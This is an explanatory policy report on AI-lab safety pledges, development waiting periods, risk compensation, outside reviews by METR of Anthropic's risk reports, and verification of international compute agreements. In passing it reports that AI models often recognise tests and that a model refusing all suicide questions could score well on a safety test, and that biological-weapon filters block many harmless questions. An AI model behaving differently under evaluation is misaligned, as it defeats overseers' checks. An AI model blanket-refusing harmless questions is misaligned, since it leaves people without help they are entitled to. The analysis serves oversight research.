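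Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes future models more capable. It proposed that a law require 60 to 90 days. The AI Futures Project expects these waiting periods to matter more, because AI already speeds up AI research. In its estimates, it assumes the waits continue throughout the period of rapid progress.

| Measure | Median delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Median delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
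|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from a model with very wide ranges, so they are better for comparing the measures than for predicting dates.

The estimated training delay of two or three days weakens both the case for it and the case against it, because it gives society hardly any extra time to prepare and Chinese developers hardly any chance to catch up. The whole six weeks would equal an eighth to a quarter of a lead of six to 12 months. The risk of a hardware overhang is also small, because chips improve by about 3 percent in six weeks at the rate Belrose assumes.

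The delay could matter more in Anthropic's race with OpenAI. In a statement quoted in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), Anthropic had said that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without creating wider deliberation. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost much of a several-month lead by holding back a model called Mythos from February to June. In its share prospectus, the company also warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

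Whether losing the lead makes the world less safe depends on who takes it. If Anthropic lost the lead to an equally careful developer, it would lose sales, but the risk would stay about the same, just as it would if all development shifted from one country to an equally careful one.

A competitor might also copy the restraint. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "race to the top", in which good practices help a company recruit staff and its rivals then adopt them. On 12 September, Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman said the same day that OpenAI would do the same. Mowshowitz welcomes the promise but reports that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they described. Admitting evaluators is also a much smaller sacrifice than giving up months of progress, so this example doesn't show that rivals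 would match a real pause. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic's efforts to stay in front also push its rivals to develop AI faster, and that it could still set an example from second place.

### Fear of losing the race

Amodei favours slowing down but calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Others use the same fear to argue against much milder rules. Abiri calls this argument the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says it makes sense only if three assumptions hold: a technological lead lasts, safety rules slow developers a great deal, and the extra speed brings more security than the rules would.

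Abiri's "Mutually Assured Deregulation" disputes three arguments for dropping AI safeguards to compete with other countries. It argues that competitors copy AI advances within months, so a country gives up its safeguards permanently for a brief advantage. Clear rules can help developers by reducing uncertainty about what the law allows. Dropping safeguards also exposes a country to cyberattacks, biological weapons and eventually AI that nobody can control. The title refers to what happens if two countries deregulate because they fear each other, which leaves both less safe and gives neither a lasting lead.

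The case for keeping safeguards is strongest when they are modest. If American developers are seven months ahead, roughly the average gap since 2023, and safety rules slow them by 10 percent, they lose 1.2 months of their lead each year. The lead would then last almost six years even if Chinese developers kept up their full speed. Chinese developers might also slow down, because some of their progress comes from copying American models. Mowshowitz likewise thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

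Rivals' ability to copy quickly is a weaker argument for a long pause by one country. If rivals can catch up within months, a country with a seven-month lead would lose it well before a two-year pause ended. Abiri can reply that the lead was never worth much, but that would not reassure someone who thinks the next leader will be more reckless.

Lifland accepts that an American slowdown could not last long enough by itself. The AI Futures Project thinks making advanced AI safe would take many years, far longer than the American lead. It recommends that the United States pause as soon as possible, partly to show China it is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind. This limits how much of its lead the United States would lose in a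 failed attempt, provided that American officials can judge how fast China is moving.

Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the US and Chinese governments both dismissed Amodei's call to slow down in September. Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins", and Beijing called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". The two countries have since taken smaller steps, including a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but a joint pause would require much more. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that, according to Anthropic, such a pause would hold only if the leading laboratories took part and credibly showed that they had slowed down.

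## How commitments that cannot be checked create false confidence

A laboratory that agrees to slow down has to decide how far to trust its rivals' promises to do the same, and that trust can be dangerous when nobody can check the promises. A pledge or a passed test reassures people, who may then relax other precautions. For example, a hospital might skip its own tests of an AI model, or a legislature might drop a bill. If people relax more than the actual fall in risk justifies, the result can be more harm than if nobody had promised anything.

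### A worked example

Suppose 100 developers have promised to take a safety precaution, and 30 of them secretly don't. Inspectors check everyone but catch only a fifth of the offenders. They remove those six developers from the market and pass the other 94, of which 24 are in breach. The chance that a developer with a pass is in breach is

24 ÷ 94 = 25.5%

which is only slightly lower than the original 30 percent. A customer who believed that the inspectors caught nine offenders in ten would put it at 3 ÷ 73, or about 4 percent.

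Now suppose customers trust the passes and use each approved developer's AI 50% more. If only developers in breach cause harm, and harm is proportional to use, expected harm rises from 30 units to 24 × 1.5 = 36. Without the extra use, the inspections would have cut it to 24.

If inspectors catch a share *c* of offenders and use grows by a share *g*, harm rises above its starting level when

(1 − c) × (1 + g) > 1

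| Share of offenders caught | Growth in use above which harm exceeds its starting level |
|---|---|
| 0% | Any growth |
| 20% | 25% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 80% | 400% |
| 90% | 900% |

These limits depend heavily on the quality of the inspections, not on the number of offenders. If inspectors catch nobody, any extra AI use that the passes encourage does harm.

So far the example assumes that the promise changed nobody's conduct. If 40 developers would have skipped the precaution without a promise and 30 skip it with one, the promise reduces harm from 40 units to 36, despite the false confidence it creates.

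### Whether people take more risks when they feel protected

Economists have studied this reaction, called *risk compensation*, mostly in drivers. In the 1960s the United States began to require seat belts and other safety features in new cars. Engineering studies implied that highway deaths would have been about 20 percent higher without them. Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, argued that drivers took more risks because accidents had become less dangerous for them. Peltzman's figures suggested that the rules had saved some people inside cars but led to more pedestrian deaths. Peltzman was most confident in the finding, quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), that safety regulation "has not affected the highway death rate". Even in this famous result, riskier driving cancelled out the rules' benefit but did not raise the overall death rate, so the rules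 did not backfire.

Later researchers mostly found a smaller reaction than Peltzman did. Peltzman used trends in published death figures. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, pointed to several studies in which seat belts and the required designs substantially reduced deaths among car occupants. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some extra risk-taking, but much less than the devices' direct benefit. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with better data and found little or no reaction. *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data* notes that most tests found some reaction but used aggregate data, which cannot show how individual drivers responded.

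Peltzman has since called the study "a primitive piece of work" in Chicago Booth's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, and he says the remaining debate is about how large the reaction is in particular cases.

People seem to offset safety improvements more when they are racing. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* found that Formula One drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer. On average, the safety changes made between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged. A racing driver gains more than a commuter by turning extra safety into speed, and AI companies competing for the lead may have a similar incentive.

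An empty pledge offers no protection, so any drop in precautions it causes leaves people worse off. Seat belts, by contrast, do protect people, so drivers would have to become much more reckless before belts caused a net increase in deaths. It is plausible that AI companies' pledges create false confidence, but nobody has measured whether hospitals, investors or governments take fewer precautions because of them.

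### What AI companies promised

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to have outsiders search their models for dangerous flaws and to protect the models from theft. Nine more companies had signed by July 2024, but the White House assigned nobody to monitor compliance. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for the answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024.

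The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest, at 13 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need to copy it. They averaged 17 percent there, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, so a company could score zero and still guard its models well. It might keep its security measures secret to avoid helping thieves, and some signatories develop few models. Outsiders could confirm about half of the pledge, but the scores don't measure whether it changed what the companies did. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can give the illusion of significant action when a company has changed nothing.

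The original wording also let companies do little, because it covered only models more powerful than any already released. A company could sign and then release a model no better than GPT-4 without any of the commitments applying. In September 2023 the White House changed the wording to cover models more powerful than the company's own best.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four others joined later. According to the law firm Freshfields, each company agreed to state which levels of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those levels. Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, but to check whether it would stop development, outsiders would need to know the results of its own tests, including tests of unreleased models.

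The companies had until the next summit, in February 2025, to publish their frameworks. The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, reported that month that most signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not kept every part of the promise. By December, 12 of the 20 had published frameworks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models and companies' claims about them.

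Companies can also change their frameworks after publishing them. In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision that lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic adopted a third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in early 2026. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin has criticised the company for abandoning its promise that, whatever its competitors did, it would slow down or stop if it could not provide enough assurance about the risks.

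In a reply reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility and listed safety measures that had cost Anthropic money. For example, its filters against biological weapons block so many harmless questions that competitors advertise looser ones. Outsiders can observe such measures, and a company that cared little about safety would have less reason to pay for them, so they are better evidence than a promise. But they don't commit the company to anything in the future.

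In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that the new policy is a plan and contains no commitments, since Anthropic can change it whenever it likes. He reports that many people had relied on the earlier promises when making important decisions. This is the most direct evidence that an AI pledge has created false confidence, but it comes from a critic who doesn't say how many people relied on the promises or how much doing so harmed them.

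In September 2026 the White House obtained a new pledge that provides for more checking. Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of oversight: controls on the models, an internal team to test the controls, an independent outside auditor and a committee of the board. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government does not appoint a common auditor or require a particular testing method. Each company can therefore presumably choose its own auditor.

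An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how unreliable audits can give regulators false confidence. Factories there hired and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories began to pollute less even though the pollution limits had not changed.

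### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes reports on the risks from its models and has let METR review parts of them. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic argued that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

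This reassurance weakens as Anthropic trains more capable models. A customer or official who remembers only that METR agreed with Anthropic could easily be too confident about the next model.

The review was also a limited check. The three reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed or redacted their work, although it made no redactions. Examples left out of the public version led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. People who read only the public report would therefore have been more reassured than the reviewers were.

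METR had more access when it examined whether Anthropic's models could dangerously speed up AI research. In May, METR (2026) had concluded that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim that this risk was very low. METR then spent about 11 weeks studying internal data and also interviewed staff for a second review. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

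METR also found that the public report understated how much AI development was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic redacted some of the evidence, arguing that it was commercially sensitive and could help others speed up their research. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR for part of its conclusion, as they would otherwise have had to trust Anthropic. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) adds that METR's access still depends on company policy, whereas bank examiners work under rigorous standards of independence.

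Reviewers also depend on the quality of a company's tests. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports Anthropic's example of a model that refuses to answer any question about suicide. It would do well on a test that counted refusals but fail to direct people in crisis to help. AI models also often recognise tests, which makes a pass weaker evidence, and Anthropic acknowledges in its *Risk Report* (2026) that they may do so more often than it believes.

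### Arms treaties with and without inspections

The Soviet Union secretly broke the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The treaty forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but does not provide for inspections. A government that suspected a breach could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soon after signing, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that helped develop weapons from anthrax, plague and other diseases. The whole Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people.

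In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth, but Western governments began to understand the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme only when one of its leading scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

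It is less clear that the treaty backfired. President Richard Nixon had already renounced American biological weapons in 1969, so the treaty did not mislead the United States into disarming. The Soviet Union had been working on such weapons for decades and would probably have continued without a treaty. The treaty would have made the world less safe mainly if it led other countries to neglect their defences. American research on biological defence shrank in the 1970s, but Nixon's decision could explain that equally well.

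Treaties with inspections have a better record, though not a perfect one. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each country allowed the other's inspectors to watch it destroy missiles and to be stationed outside one of its missile plants. By 1991 the two had destroyed 2,692 missiles. The right to inspect ended in 2001, and in 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile that the treaty banned. The treaty collapsed in 2019.

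The timing fits the idea that inspections had discouraged cheating, but relations between the two countries had also deteriorated. American intelligence agencies detected the missile without inspections, so a treaty's own procedures are only one way to catch a breach. Inspectors can also miss things. They supervised the destruction of the chemical weapons that Syria declared in 2013, but international investigators later concluded that Syrian forces had used the nerve agent sarin in 2017.

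### What the United States and China wrote down

Washington and Beijing made several statements about AI in the autumn of 2026, and the most ambitious seems to have no written text. They announced the more practical measures in September, after Xi visited Washington. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that they would create a channel for communicating about AI incidents and hold talks on AI in November. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that both measures were part of an eight-point consensus that China's foreign ministry published.

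In November Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, then told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He also claimed that neither side would launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, gave a broader and vaguer account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), in which Xi called on the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included the military agreement.

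Xi's earlier agreement with President Joe Biden was narrower but better recorded. In November 2024 the two affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that the White House said this in a statement and an official Chinese summary echoed it.

| Understanding | Public record | How the other side could check it |
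|---|---|---|
| Humans control the use of nuclear weapons (2024) | White House statement and Chinese summary | No agreed method |
| AI incident channel and talks (September 2026) | Statements from both governments | See whether the other side answers and attends |
| AI stays under human control (November 2026) | Xinhua's account of Xi's remarks | No agreed method |
| Humans take part in military decisions that use AI (November 2026) | Bessent's interview | No agreed method |

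TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the US and Chinese governments have not explained how they would monitor compliance. They have also not defined a major military operation or how much human involvement is required. If an officer spends two seconds approving each of 500 targets chosen by an AI system, the two governments could disagree about whether a human made the decision.

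So far there is little sign that these statements have made either government complacent. Bessent said the agreement would not affect the competition for AI supremacy, and Washington had tightened its chip restrictions that same week. Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". False confidence requires people to trust the promise, and these two governments do not seem to trust each other much. The public and other governments could still wrongly believe that the two countries have dealt with the danger of autonomous weapons.

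### Which AI commitments outsiders could verify

AI resembles missiles in that training a frontier model requires large data centres, which use a great deal of electricity and are hard to hide. But it also resembles biological weapons, because a data centre, like a biology laboratory, can do civilian or military work while looking the same from outside.

| Commitment | What outsiders can check now | What they would still need |
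|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Whether the company has published it | Nothing more |
| Admit outside evaluators | Whether the evaluators got in and what they may report | Access that the company can't withdraw |
| Protect model weights from theft | Very little | Confidential security inspections |
| Limit the compute used in training | Where many large data centres are | Reliable records of what the chips calculated |
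| Keep humans in military decisions | Almost nothing | Access to secret command systems |

Recent technical work has focused on compute. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers rules that would apply only to projects using thousands of chips for several months. Inspectors would need to establish which models, data and code a developer had used so that they could run their own tests. The study proposes six layers of verification, including security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for employees who report violations. Engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of the devices.

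Several imperfect layers can catch far more than one. In the worked example, inspectors caught a fifth of offenders. If six independent layers each caught a fifth, the share of offenders who escaped them all would be

0.8⁶ = 26%

The chance that a developer with a pass was in breach would fall from 25.5 percent to about 10 percent. Use would then have to grow by more than 280 percent before harm exceeded its starting level. The layers would catch fewer offenders if one trick could defeat several of them, such as a government hiding an entire data centre.

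Hidden chips are a serious problem for any agreement to limit compute. If Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling into China is right, 5% of the smuggled computing power, gathered in one place, could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about three months. Export controls have encouraged this smuggling and so made a later agreement with China harder to verify.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends that governments start some work early, including tracking existing chips and the supply chain for new ones. It also recommends developing data centres that both sides trust and chips that can run models but not train them. It concludes that verifying many agreements is probably feasible, even if governments need to do it very soon, provided they have the political will and the monitored countries cooperate to some extent.

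Even perfect verification can create false confidence if it covers the wrong thing. DeepSeek's R1 model, for example, would have passed an inspection enforcing a limit of 10²⁶ operations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that governments need to analyze separately whether a technical rule would achieve their aim.

### The case for unverified pledges

A pledge that nobody can fully verify may still be better than none, because a written promise gives critics something to measure a company against. The Midas Project could say that companies had missed a deadline only because they had agreed to one, and Calvin could object to Anthropic's new policy because the old one contained a promise to stop. When companies publicly change or break their promises, they also warn people not to rely too much on such promises.

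Pledges can also establish norms. The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention, but it had to hide its weapons programme and lie about the deaths in Sverdlovsk. Once Pasechnik had exposed the programme, Britain and the United States had a stronger case for demanding that Moscow end it because Moscow had already agreed to the ban.

Some voluntary commitments later become law. In Seoul in 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and since January 2026 California has required the largest developers to publish and follow them. The White House Accord also leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law. Voluntary pledges can also outlast official policy. Wang and colleagues point out that the 2023 commitments remained in place after the government rescinded Biden's executive order on AI.

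However, a law that holds companies to their own frameworks can give them a reason to promise less. Calvin says the separate framework Anthropic wrote to comply with such laws is weaker than the company's own policy and has no binding provisions on how the company uses models internally. Legislators can reduce this incentive by specifying what a framework must contain.

Governments could also make voluntary pledges easier to check at little cost. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report, six months after making a commitment, what they have done about each part and whether the commitment led them to change anything. A company could exaggerate, but it would have to make specific claims that employees, auditors and journalists could test.
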